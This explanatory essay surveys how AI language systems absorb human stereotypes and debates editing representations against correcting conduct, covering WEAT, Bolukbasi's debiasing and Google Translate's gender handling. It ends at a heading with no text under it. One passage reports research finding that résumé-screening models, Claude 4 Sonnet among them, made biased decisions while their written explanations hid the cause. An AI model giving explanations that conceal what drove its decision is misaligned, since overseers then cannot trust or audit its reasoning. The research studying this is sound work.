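# Should human prejudice be edited out of AI systems, and who decides what counts as prejudice?

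## What AI systems learn from human language, and what can be edited

AI systems that handle language, from translation software to chatbots, learn from text that people wrote. They learn grammar and facts from it, and also what people tend to mention together, such as flowers with pleasant words, nurses with women, and the first names of some ethnic groups with unpleasant words. A learned link like this is an association, and a widely held association about a social group is a stereotype, whether or not it matches the facts. Since about 2016, researchers have disagreed over what AI makers should do about these stereotypes. Some want to edit them out by changing the text a system learns from or the numbers inside it, while others would leave the learned associations in place and correct how the system acts. Both approaches require someone to decide which associations are prejudices, and companies,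 academics and governments all now claim a say in that decision.

In machine learning, "bias" can mean any systematic tendency, and a system with none would have learned nothing. "Prejudice" has a narrower meaning, which is a bias that somebody has judged to be wrong.

Translation gives a clear example. Turkish uses one pronoun, "o", for both "he" and "she". *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) reports that Google Translate turned "O bir doktor. O bir hemşire." into "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." The same thing happened with Finnish, Estonian, Hungarian and Persian. The Turkish doesn't indicate the doctor's sex, so the software chose a pronoun based on what it had learned elsewhere. An earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam,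 Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), tested 50 occupation words. Most were translated with "he" and about a quarter with "she", and the researchers could predict the pronoun almost perfectly using word representations that others had built from web text. So the pronouns were probably not a quirk of Google's code, since two quite different programs had learned the same pattern from ordinary writing.

### How a system gets meaning from context

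The underlying idea dates from the 1950s, when linguists noticed that words with similar meanings tend to turn up in similar surroundings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, illustrate it with the word "ongchoi". A reader who has never met the word, but who sees it sautéed with garlic and served over rice, will guess that it is a leafy green, because spinach and chard keep the same company. (It is water spinach.)

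A computer can make the same guess by counting. Jurafsky and Martin count how often three context words appear within a few words of "cherry", "digital" and "information" in Wikipedia:

| | pie | data | computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

Each row is a vector, which is just a list of numbers. One can picture it as an arrow, with each number giving the distance to travel along one axis. Two words with similar habits have arrows that point in similar directions, and the usual measure of this is the cosine of the angle between them:

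cos(v, w) = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + vₙwₙ) / (|v| × |w|)

Here |v| is the length of the arrow. Dividing by the lengths keeps common words, which have bigger counts, from looking similar to everything. A cosine of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, 0 means they are at a right angle, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. The cosine is 0.996 for "digital" and "information", but only 0.018 for "cherry" and "information".

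Real systems compress these tables of counts into word embeddings, which give each word a vector of perhaps 300 numbers. The program word2vec starts with a random vector for each word, then goes through the text, moving each word's vector toward those of its neighbors and away from those of randomly chosen words. GloVe, another widely used method, works from ratios of co-occurrence probabilities across the whole collection. Compression improves performance, but the individual numbers no longer have a clear interpretation, so an engineer can't remove gender from a GloVe vector by deleting a single number.

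The language models behind current chatbots learn by predicting the next word in very large amounts of text. They compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word, so the "mouse" on a desk and the "mouse" in a field get different vectors. *Masked Language Models*, another chapter from the same textbook, explains that these contextual vectors tend to point in similar directions, so even two randomly chosen words can have a cosine close to 1. Researchers therefore usually rescale the vectors before comparing them.

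### Measuring an association

Caliskan and colleagues adapted their test from a psychological one, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. In the IAT, a person sorts words as fast as possible using two buttons. Most people are quicker when flowers share a button with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairings are reversed. The difference in reaction time measures the association.

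The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) puts cosines in the place of reaction times. It needs two sets of target words, X and Y (say, technical and caring occupations), and two sets of attribute words, A and B (say, male and female terms). For a single word w, the association is

s(w, A, B) = average cosine of w with the words in A − average cosine of w with the words in B

and the effect size is

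d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all words in X and Y

A small example with invented cosines shows the arithmetic. Let X be "engineer" and "programmer", and Y be "librarian" and "nurse".

| Target word | Average cosine with male terms | Average cosine with female terms | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0.60 | 0.25 | +0.35 |
| programmer | 0.45 | 0.40 | +0.05 |
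| librarian | 0.40 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| nurse | 0.25 | 0.60 | −0.35 |

The technical words average +0.20 and the caring words −0.20, a difference of 0.40. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.25, so d = 0.40 / 0.25 = 1.6, and the highest possible value is 2. To check whether chance could produce such a gap, the test splits the target words into two equal sets in every possible way and counts how often the gap is at least as large. Four words can be split in only six ways, so even the largest gap would occur one time in six, which is too often to rule out chance. With eight words in each set, the size of several sets in the study, there are 12,870 possible splits.

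The value of d is relative. A large d means that "engineer" leans more male than "nurse" does, but not necessarily that "engineer" leans male by itself. If all four words were 0.2 closer to the male terms, every s would rise by 0.2 and d would still be 1.6.

### What the GloVe vectors contained

Caliskan and colleagues tested vectors that the developers of GloVe had already built from 840 billion tokens (roughly, words) of web text. The team took its word lists from published psychology experiments, which kept it from choosing words to suit the result. It also repeated every test on word2vec vectors built from about 100 billion tokens of Google News. The effect sizes were as follows.

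| First pairing, against the second | People (IAT) | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers–pleasant, insects–unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Instruments–pleasant, weapons–unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| European American names–pleasant, African American names–unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| Male names–career, female names–family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Mathematics–male, arts–female | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
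| Science–male, arts–female | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Mental illness–temporary, physical illness–permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| Young people's names–pleasant, old people's names–unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 | −0.08 |

Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 a large effect. But the first column measures variation among people and the other two measure variation among words, so the 1.81 for career and family does not mean the web is more than twice as sexist as the people who took the test. Caliskan and colleagues warn against that reading.

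In the word2vec column, the effect for ethnic names falls by more than half, and the one for age disappears. The 2016 draft described the word2vec replication as a success in every experiment, but the published paper reports the failure on age. Caliskan and colleagues point to the smaller collection of text, in which uncommon names appear too rarely to give steady counts. This explanation is plausible, and it means that the gender results, which hardly change between the two sets of vectors, are more reliable than the results that depend on names like "Ethel" or "Latisha".

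They also tested names from a hiring experiment by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who had sent nearly 5,000 résumés, identical except for the applicant's name, to 1,300 job advertisements. European American names drew 50% more interview offers than African American names. In the GloVe vectors, the European American names were also more strongly associated with pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50 or 1.28 depending on the list of pleasant words used. This is consistent with the idea that associations in language contribute to discrimination in hiring, but it doesn't establish it, because the test measured word associations and not employers' decisions.

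The associations described so far are attitudes. To test for facts as well, Caliskan and colleagues devised the Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT), a companion to WEAT. It computes a score for each word much as WEAT does, then divides it by the standard deviation of that word's cosines with all the attribute words. The researchers then check whether the scores correlate with a real quantity. For 50 occupations, the correlation with the percentage of US workers in the job who were women, from 2015 government statistics, was 0.90. For 50 first names that both sexes use, such as Kelly, Casey and Jordan, the correlation with gender data from the 1990 census was 0.84.

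These numbers are striking for a program that has only seen which words appear near each other. But a correlation measures whether the scores rise in step with the facts, not how much they rise. If the vectors made every gap between male and female jobs 50% larger, the correlation would still be 0.90. Jurafsky and Martin, summarizing later studies, write that embeddings amplify gender associations beyond what is in the text, and that the result is more lopsided than the actual labor market. So the vectors may well misstate the distances between occupations, even though they put them in largely the right order.

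Newer embedding models show similar patterns. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applies the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) to two current models, Gemma-embedding and Qwen3-embedding. It compares 20 job postings in "agentic" language, which stresses drive and independence, with 20 in "communal" language, which stresses warmth and cooperation. The agentic postings were more strongly associated with men than the communal ones were, with effect sizes from 1.01 to 1.45. The study tested hiring behavior in separate chat models, so this result does not explain what a chatbot will do. But researchers still regularly use cosine measures of gender. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) applies one to 12 models, from word2vec to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large.

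### Why one procedure yields all of it

Word vectors trained on human text associate flowers with pleasant words, African American names with unpleasant words, and nurses with women. The first association is harmless, the second is harmful, and the third reflects the fact that most nurses are women. The training procedure can't distinguish among them because its only input is words and their neighbors. The vector for "nurse" ends up near the vector for "she" partly because people write about real nurses, most of whom are women, and partly because people assume a nurse is a woman when they don't know. A news report about a real nurse and a joke about an imaginary one can shift the vector in the same direction, and the trained vector combines their effects without recording what each sentence contributed.

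Next-word prediction works the same way. A newer draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) lists four sentences from which a model could learn something by guessing the last word. It could learn from the first three that roses and peonies are flowers, that the square root of 4 is 2, and who wrote *A Room of One's Own*. The fourth begins "The professor said that" and continues with "he". The task is the same each time, and a model that predicts the first three well will also predict the fourth well.

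Caliskan-Islam and colleagues wrote in 2016 that "bias is the regularities discovered". They used "prejudice" for the harmful biases, and held that only their consequences distinguish them from other biases. The 2017 paper instead calls the harmful associations "stereotyped" and the actions people or machines base on them "prejudiced". This moves the fault from what a system has learned to what it does, and much of the later dispute is about whether that move is right.

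### Where one can intervene

Suppose an engineer wants the Turkish doctor to come out differently. There are four places to work.

The first thing developers can edit is the training data. They can drop the worst text, write new text, or add a copy of each sentence with the pronouns swapped, and then train the system on the result. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues suggested choosing collections of text with as little prejudice as possible, and using their own tests to find them.

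Engineers can also edit a model's internal representations. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed finding a gender direction in word embeddings, which represent words as vectors, and removing it from the vectors for words like "programmer". A word embedding is a fixed table, so an engineer can edit it once. A modern language model computes new vectors for every sentence, so any edit has to change the model's parameters or the computation as it runs.

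The third place is later training, after the model has learned from raw text, when developers show it examples of good answers or reward the answers they prefer. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) followed one model, the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, through three such stages. They asked it for short stories about workers in 15 occupations without giving the worker's gender, and used a second model to classify the gender in each of 9,600 stories. Compared with the model before any later training, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after the first stage, 2.77 after the second and 3.14 after the third. By then women were overrepresented, relative to the US workforce, in all but the most male-dominated jobs. But the stories still followed occupational stereotypes. Across the stages, the odds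 of a female character were about eight times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and less than a hundredth as high for a carpenter as for an artist.

Gadhia and colleagues also could not trace the shift to a simple imbalance in the first-stage examples. Female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7%, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were of men. The evidence comes from one small model, but it suggests that counting pronouns in the data is a poor way to predict the effect of training.

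Later training has had more direct success in translation. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) reports that such training reduces the masculine default of language models used as translators. Zahraei and Emami (2025), in *Translate With Care*, trained an older open translation model, mBART-50, on sentences from genderless languages, each naming two people and then using a pronoun. The retrained model handled 87.6% of the test sentences correctly, against 35.4% for a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and 22.8% for Google Translate. The retrained model's general translation quality fell slightly. Where the original leaves the person's sex open, Zahraei and Emami counted "one" as the correct English pronoun, choosing it over "they" because "they" can be plural.

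The last place to edit is the output, or the decision that somebody bases on it. In December 2018, Google Translate began to offer two translations, so that the Turkish "o bir doktor", an example from Google's announcement, gives both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor". *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) describes the later version. The system translates as before. If the English has a gender that the source lacks, a second program rewrites the sentence with the other gender, and a final check confirms that nothing else has changed. Johnson defines bias narrowly, as choosing a gender the source doesn't specify, and reports that the later version reduced it by 95% for Turkish, compared with 60% for the earlier one.

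The extra step leaves the translator's learned associations unchanged, so they can still affect translations wherever the step does not run. Google tells users on a help page that the paired translations do not work with all of the product's options. In 2025, Zahraei and Emami still found that Google Translate chose male pronouns four to six times as often as female ones in contexts of leadership and professional success.

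Choosing among the four places means taking a position on three questions. The first is whether to remove the associations or only stop the system from acting on them. The second is what else an edit might damage. The gender information that makes the doctor "he" also lets the vectors recover who works in which job and which names belong mostly to women, so an edit meant to change the pronoun may damage that information too. The third is whose standard applies. Google settled on showing both pronouns, and Zahraei and Emami on "one". The table also shows that mental illness sits closer than physical illness to words like "unstable" and "fleeting", and somebody would first have to decide whether that needs correcting.

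## The case for removing stereotypes from the representation

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) makes the best-known case for editing a model's internal representations, in this case word embeddings. It works mainly with the word2vec vectors from Google News, which cover 3 million words and phrases. These vectors can solve analogy puzzles by arithmetic. "Man" minus "woman" gives roughly the same vector as "king" minus "queen", so a program can complete "man is to king as woman is to ..." with "queen". The same arithmetic completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to ..." with "homemaker". Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to edit the vectors so that they would still produce "queen" for the first analogy but no longer produce "homemaker" for the second.

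### One repair for many products

Training an embedding takes hundreds of gigabytes of text, so most developers download a finished one and build on it. Bolukbasi and colleagues mention uses such as web search, résumé parsing and sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative). Deery and Bailey (2022) point out in *The Bias Dilemma* that the people who publish an embedding may never hear about most of the products that use it. They would rather correct outputs, but they explain why so many researchers prefer to repair the shared model. Every product built on a repaired embedding starts out with the repair, though a later step can bring the bias back. Otherwise, each product team has to find and fix the bias separately, and some teams won't.

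James Zou, one of the five researchers behind the 2016 paper, compares an embedding to a dictionary that translates English into vectors. According to the trade publication DataIQ, Zou told an audience at Imperial College London that a dictionary shouldn't define a nurse as a woman. This is a good argument about what words mean, because no definition of "nurse" mentions sex. But an embedding also records how people use words, which some products need.

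### How use can amplify a stereotype

Bolukbasi and colleagues also argue that software can make a stereotype worse than it was in the text. Suppose somebody searches for "cmu computer science phd student". Carnegie Mellon University's directory had 127 student pages that were nearly identical except for the names. An embedding can improve this search, because it places "graduate research assistant" near "phd student". It also places computing terms closer to men's names than to women's. If two pages differ only in the names John and Mary, John's page ranks above Mary's.

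A ranking turns a small difference in score into a fixed order. If John's page scored only 0.001 higher than Mary's, it would still come first every time, and someone who reads only the top few results might never see hers. Women in computer science would then be harder to find than before, which could widen the gap that produced the association.

Bolukbasi and colleagues call this example hypothetical, and they didn't measure any search engine's rankings. DataIQ mentions a later experiment by Zou in which gender affected the ranking of such pages, but gives no figures.

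Deery and Bailey describe two other ways a stereotype can grow. A model's output may reach many more people than the original writers did, and repetition makes people more likely to believe a claim. Some of those people then write text that developers use to train the next model. Van der Wal (2026) makes a similar point about chatbots in *Taking a Step Back*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Amsterdam. Van der Wal answers the objection that language models merely mirror reality by arguing that training text overrepresents some voices, and that a model in wide use helps shape what people consider normal. On this view, the harm comes from millions of small repetitions, so no single output would show it.

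These are reasons to worry about stereotypes in software, but they don't establish how far an engineer should reduce them. If amplification were the only problem, it would be enough to reduce each association to its level in the text, or to match the real share of women in each job. Bolukbasi and colleagues go further by setting the association to zero for every word that isn't gendered by definition, which needs a separate argument.

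### Neutrality when in doubt

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend that developers "err on the side of neutrality" and use the edited vectors as much as possible, because of the risk of amplifying discrimination. They accept that the link between "computer programmer" and "he" could be a useful statistic in some applications, which might use the original vectors.

Removing stereotypes is a reasonable default for a general-purpose embedding. Its publisher doesn't know whether a given user will study labor statistics or rank job applicants, and a mistake is worse in the second case because it harms the applicants, who probably won't find out. The default is also easy to reverse, since anyone who needs the original vectors can still download them. The argument would be much weaker for a model released only in an edited version, because a researcher who needed the original statistics could not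 recover them.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also answer the objection that one should debias society and leave the embeddings alone. They reply that edited embeddings could reduce bias in society in a small way, and that machine learning should at least not amplify it. The second, more modest claim is convincing, because people can work on both society and embeddings, and embeddings are far quicker to change. The first is a hope, since the 2016 experiments measured vectors and ratings of analogies and could not have shown any effect on society.

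### Finding the gender direction and removing it

The method starts by looking for a direction in the embedding that corresponds to gender. The difference between a single pair of words, such as "woman" and "man", is unreliable because "man" can also mean humanity, or serve as an exclamation or a verb, as in "man the station". Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore used ten pairs of female and male words, including pronouns ("she" and "he"), relatives ("mother" and "father") and a pair of first names ("Mary" and "John"). They took the difference within each pair and applied principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. A single direction, which they called g, accounted for most of the variation, far more than one direction would for ten random vectors.

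The next step, neutralizing, removes the part of a word's vector that lies along g and then stretches what remains back to length 1:

new w = (w − (w · g)g) / |w − (w · g)g|

Here w · g is the dot product, which for vectors of length 1 is the same as the cosine.

In an invented example with two numbers per word, the gender direction is (1, 0), "she" is (0.8, 0.6), "he" is (−0.8, 0.6) and "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8). The cosine of "nurse" with "she" is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and with "he" it is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. Neutralizing sets the first number of "nurse" to 0, which leaves (0, 0.8), and stretching that to length 1 gives (0, 1). The cosine of "nurse" is then 0.6 with both "she" and "he".

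This works neatly because "she" and "he" differ only in their first number. Real pairs differ in other ways too. In the Google News vectors, "babysit" is much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", and neutralizing "babysit" doesn't remove the whole gap. So the method has another step, equalizing, which gives both members of a pair the same vector apart from gender. It averages the two vectors, removes any gender component from the average to get a vector ν, and sets the pair to

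ν + √(1 − |ν|²) g  and  ν − √(1 − |ν|²) g

Another invented example uses three numbers per word, the first of which represents gender. "Babysit" is (0, 1, 0) after neutralizing, and "regulation" is (0, 0, 1).

| | grandmother | grandfather |
|---|---|---|
| Vector before equalizing | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (−0.6, 0.48, 0.64) |
| Cosine with "babysit" | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Cosine with "regulation" | 0 | 0.64 |
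| Vector after equalizing | (0.70, 0.64, 0.32) | (−0.70, 0.64, 0.32) |
| Cosine with "babysit" | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Cosine with "regulation" | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Equalizing makes "grandmother" and "grandfather" equally close to "babysitting," as Bolukbasi and colleagues intended. But they acknowledge that it also erases a difference in usage, since only "grandfather" is used as a verb meaning to exempt existing cases from a regulation.

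They offer a softer variant for users who care about such losses. It looks for one transformation of the whole embedding that minimizes

(change in the dot products between all words) + λ × (gender component left in the neutral words)

with both quantities squared. The number λ sets the trade-off. A very large λ gives the same result as neutralizing, while a small one leaves the original vectors almost unchanged. The team used λ = 0.2 and found that the soft version removed less gender bias than the hard one.

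### Who is on the list

An engineer can neutralize "nurse" only after somebody has decided that it should be neutral. The gender direction doesn't help with that decision, because the words to protect and the words to change look much alike along it. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, for words gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and words gendered by stereotype, such as "sewing". They then guessed each word's gender by whether it was closer to "she" or to "he". The guess was right for 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotypical ones.

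So the team listed the gendered words to protect and treated everything else as neutral. They looked up 26,377 common words and phrases in WordNet, an electronic dictionary, and kept those whose definitions contained any of 14 terms, such as "female", "brother" or "wife". Then they checked the results by hand. They removed "mating", whose definition mentions a male and a female, because the word applies to both. They also removed "vest", whose definition mentions men's underwear, because people of every gender wear vests. When in doubt, they counted a word as neutral.

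This left 218 words. The team trained a classifier on the list and ran it on the rest of the embedding's 3 million words, which brought the total to 6,449. The classifier was right well over 99% of the time, which is easy when almost every word is neutral. Its F-score, which combines the share of gendered words it finds with the share of its finds that are correct, was only 0.63 out of 1, so the longer list probably has a fair number of mistakes.

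Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of words is subjective and should ideally depend on the application. They note that some women have beards and all men have some estrogen, yet "beard" and "estrogen" are on the protected list, as are "housewife", "handyman", "diva" and "ballerina". "Nurse" is a hard case because people of either sex can work as nurses, but the word can also mean breastfeed, which only women do. Both meanings share one vector, so neutralizing the word in the first sense also neutralizes it in the second.

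### What the tests showed

To test the edit, the team had a program generate the 150 word pairs that best fit the pattern "she is to x as he is to y". Ten US crowd workers judged each pair. Before the edit, a majority of the workers considered 19% of the pairs stereotyped, among them sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon. After the hard version of the edit, this fell to 6%. The original vectors completed "he is to doctor as she is to ..." with "nurse", and the edited ones completed it with "physician". Pairs that the workers considered appropriate, such as ovarian cancer and prostate cancer, remained after the edit.

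Six percent of the 150 pairs is nine, including hostess–bartender, maid–housekeeper and ballerina–dancer. All nine contain at least one word from the protected list, so the stereotypes that remained in this test were ones the researchers had exempted when they chose which words to protect.

The edit did little damage on standard benchmarks. On two tests of whether related words have similar vectors, the hard version changed the scores from 62.3 to 62.4 and from 54.5 to 54.1. The score on an analogy test stayed at 57.0. Results for the full 3 million words were similar.

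These tests are limited, partly because the standard way of solving analogies doesn't let a program repeat a word from the question. Even a perfectly neutral embedding could not answer "doctor" to "he is to doctor as she is to ...". Deery and Bailey cite later work by Malvina Nissim and colleagues, who argue that researchers have inferred too much bias from such puzzles. The 2016 paper also has evidence that doesn't depend on analogies. The positions of occupations between "she" and "he" correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each job is, and at 0.81 with the positions of the same jobs in a GloVe embedding. So the stereotypes were in the vectors, but the fall from 19% to 6% is only a rough measure of how much the edit removed.

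The benchmarks test whether words like "car" and "automobile" are still close together, but not whether the vectors can still predict how many nurses are women. The team also did not check systematically whether words with the same stereotype still cluster together after the edit, and later experiments found that they do. The team did look at one example, the line from "softball" to "football". Before the edit, "receptionist" and "waitress" were among the five occupations closest to the softball end. Afterward, "infielder" and "major leaguer" had moved up, though "bookkeeper" was still in the top five.

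### A test in a working classifier

The case for editing is supposed to be about products, but the 2016 experiments didn't include one. Bolukbasi and two colleagues at Google addressed this omission in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi, 2019). They used 397,340 online biographies to train programs that guess a person's occupation. To measure bias, they calculated the gap between the shares of men and women a program correctly identified in each of 28 occupations, then averaged the gaps. For example, if a program correctly identifies 80% of male surgeons and 70% of female surgeons, the gap for surgeons is 0.10. They also tested how well a second program could guess a person's gender from the first program's internal representation of the biography.

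| Version | Correct occupation | Average gap | Correct gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe vectors | 81.8% | 0.091 | 86% |
| Gendered words deleted from the biographies | 80.4% | 0.070 | 68% |
| 2016 method | 80.7% | 0.119 | 88% |
| 2016 method applied to every word | 81.7% | 0.069 | 66% |

The 2016 method made the bias worse. Prost and colleagues explain that about 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, but each has a small, erratic gender component in the original vectors. Together, these components partly mask the clear signal from words like "she". The 2016 method removes these components but leaves "she" intact, so the classifier can detect gender more easily.

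Applying the method to every word, including "he" and "she", cut the gap by about a quarter and barely reduced accuracy. This supports editing, since deleting the gendered words from the text narrowed the gap less and reduced accuracy more. But the method also gives "he" and "she" the same vector and removes the gender difference between "king" and "queen", so a translator could not use the embedding. The version that protects "queen" did harm in the classifier, and the version that helped there would be useless for other tasks, so the simple claim that one repair serves every product doesn't hold.

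### An early adopter

ConceptNet, an open collection of common-sense knowledge developed by researchers at the company Luminoso, adopted the method in April 2017. One of its developers had built a program to rate restaurants from the text of reviews and noticed that it rated Mexican restaurants too low. The program treated "Mexican" as a bad word because the word often appears near "illegal" on the web, not because of anything in the reviews. The developer describes the problem in *You weren’t supposed to actually implement it, Google* and earlier posts on ConceptNet's blog. This is a better example than the search for John and Mary because it happened, and because the stereotype did damage in a product that had nothing to do with immigration.

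ConceptNet's developer extended the edit to ethnicity and religion. No crowd ratings were available to show which ethnic associations were inappropriate, so the developer reduced the correlation between words for groups of people and words with a positive or negative tone. The blog includes a comparison of embeddings in a simple sentiment program. With GloVe vectors, "My name is Emily" scored 2.23 and "My name is Shaniqua" scored −0.47. A statistic for the differences between ethnic groups of names, where lower is better, was 13.0 for GloVe, 15.6 for word2vec and 3.8 for ConceptNet's edited vectors. The edited vectors were also the most accurate, at 97.5% compared with 95.0% for GloVe.

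This comparison can't support the developer's conclusion that "there is no trade-off", because ConceptNet's vectors combine word2vec and GloVe with a large body of structured knowledge, which could account for the higher accuracy by itself. An earlier post has a fairer comparison, between ConceptNet's vectors before and after the edit. The edit lowered the word-similarity score by about 1%, which is still a good result. The restaurant case counts against Deery and Bailey's prediction that edited models will be a poor fit for sentiment analysis. They think the task needs an accurate picture of how people use words, but that picture caused the error in the restaurant case.

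ConceptNet kept the edit in its later releases. DataIQ reports that Google, Twitter, Microsoft and Facebook were using debiased embeddings, but its only source is Zou.

### The case since 2025

Few developers now build products on word2vec. Most use large language models, which can follow instructions, so they could tell the model not to discriminate instead of editing it. The strongest recent argument for editing is that such instructions don't work reliably.

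In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models screen résumés that differed only in signs of the applicant's race or gender. With a short prompt and an instruction against bias, the models treated the groups almost equally. Then the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture from Meta's careers page. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap between the interview rates of Black and White applicants rose from 2% to 11%. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, leading commercial models of the time, developed gaps of 6% to 9%. Reading the models' written reasoning didn't reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's race or gender changed, but its explanations never mentioned either one.

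Karvonen and Marks propose an edit adapted from neutralizing. They find a direction for race and one for gender by comparing the model's average internal values for each group. Then, while the model runs, they set every value along each direction to the midpoint between the groups. If one group averages 3 and the other 5, every applicant gets a 4. Setting the value to zero, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did, left some models unable to give a valid answer. With the midpoint edit, the gaps in the four open models they edited were typically below 1% and always below 2.5%. The edit worked even when the only clue to race was membership in a college's alumni network, although the researchers had found the direction using other material. Scores on a broad knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

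Instructions were also unreliable in other studies. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a request for reasons and a statement in favor of diversity, and neither consistently reduced gender bias in hiring. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025), a small model's racial bias score in hiring more than doubled when it was told not to discriminate, and stronger wording made it reject everyone. Editing the model's representation of race reduced its bias by 37% to 57%.

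But Nguyen and Tan also found that the edit could fail when the format of the college admissions prompt changed, even though the race representation they had found in that task also worked for hiring. Karvonen and Marks got better results with larger models and a different technique, so it's unclear how general the problem is. Editing may also have side effects. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) reports that reducing one bias frequently makes others worse, sometimes by more than the original improvement. Karvonen and Marks tested only two comparisons, Black with White and male with female, so they would not have seen this effect on other biases. Van der Wal found that changing selected components of a model can reduce bias while preserving its performance, but considers such methods insufficient on their own.

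The recent evidence also supports a narrower goal than the one from 2016. Karvonen and Marks's edit stopped race and gender from affecting a decision, whichever group had the advantage. Every gap they found favored Black applicants over White ones and women over men, so the edit was not correcting the familiar stereotype of the male programmer. They say that they did not try to remove all of the model's associations with race and gender, and that it might still link "nurse" with caregiving. A model with their edit could invite men and women to interviews at the same rate and still make every nurse a woman when asked for a story about a hospital.

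## The case for keeping what was learned and correcting conduct

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues released their draft in August 2016, about a month after Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed editing word embeddings, and included a reply. Under the heading "Awareness is better than blindness", they viewed debiasing "with skepticism". They would rather let a system learn the stereotypes in ordinary language and then teach it not to act on them.

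### The argument in steps

They didn't number their premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A program learns what words mean from regularities in how people use them. Biases are among those regularities, so bias is part of meaning.
2. Only its harm distinguishes a prejudice from any other bias, and views about what is harmful change over time and differ between cultures.
3. An association that does harm in one task may be necessary in another.
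4. A system can keep an association and still not act on it.
5. So the correction belongs at the point where the system acts, and it should suit the task.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues make the boldest claim, that "bias is meaning" and nobody can use language meaningfully without taking on human bias. Their evidence is that a single training procedure picked up harmless, factual and harmful associations.

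They cite women's careers as an example of how views change. Most people once thought women shouldn't have careers, and most Americans now think otherwise. They also ask whether the stigma of mental illness is a prejudice, and who would decide. An engineer who edits an embedding to match current views of prejudice may have to edit it again when those views change.

Their example of an association with two uses is the link between nursing and women. A program that judges job applicants shouldn't use it, but a historian who wants to know whether men or women held the jobs in a collection of old advertisements needs it.

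The case for correcting conduct instead of editing associations depends on the claim that a system can keep an association without acting on it, which is the claim with the weakest support. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues rely on an analogy with people, and cite a 2016 technical report in which scores on the Implicit Association Test didn't predict how cooperatively people behaved in a laboratory. But they also suggest that the associations of ethnic names could account for discrimination in hiring, in which case associations would affect some decisions.

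### Perception, action and Bryson's two layers

The draft treats an AI system as perception followed by action. Perception is the system's model of the world, including its word representations, and action is what it does with that model, such as ranking an applicant. On this account, Bolukbasi and colleagues' edit gives the system an incomplete picture of the world and no guidance on how to act. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues call the edit "fairness through blindness".

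They add that prejudice can return through proxies. Suppose a program rates film reviews by adding up how pleasant each word is. European American names are more closely associated with pleasant words than African American names are, so a review's score depends partly on who is in the cast. Withholding the names wouldn't solve the problem if other words also indicated the actors' race. Knowing people's group membership has a practical advantage here, since a company needs that information to compare how it treats two groups.

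Bryson, one of the three researchers, developed the idea in an April 2017 blog post, *We Didn't Prove Prejudice Is True*. She proposed giving a system an implicit layer that learns regularities from culture, without which it couldn't understand anything, and an explicit layer that takes instructions about what society currently accepts. Bryson thinks human minds may have two kinds of memory for a similar reason. People negotiated openly and decided to let women have careers, which they couldn't have done if they had relied only on what had been true before.

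Her everyday example is the phone keyboard. It predicts the next word from counts of which words usually follow which, but it never completes certain words. People do write those words, but the manufacturer has blocked them because a wrong guess would be offensive.

In a Q&A from the same month, Bryson described how this could work for whole sentences. Word embeddings would help a system interpret what is said to it and draft a reply, then explicit rules, "open to human examination", would filter the draft. A rule might change "his tie" to "their tie" in "the typical programmer likes to tie his tie in a knot". She also thought that embeddings would improve as society did if they were regularly retrained.

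The keyboard is a good example of the principle, but it is an easy case because the offense is in the word itself. Many prejudiced decisions look harmless individually. If a program rejects a qualified woman, the rejection letter may contain nothing a filter could catch, and the prejudice shows only when somebody compares her treatment with that of similar men. So an explicit layer for decisions would need to do more than check each output against a list.

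### Whether "bias is meaning" proves enough

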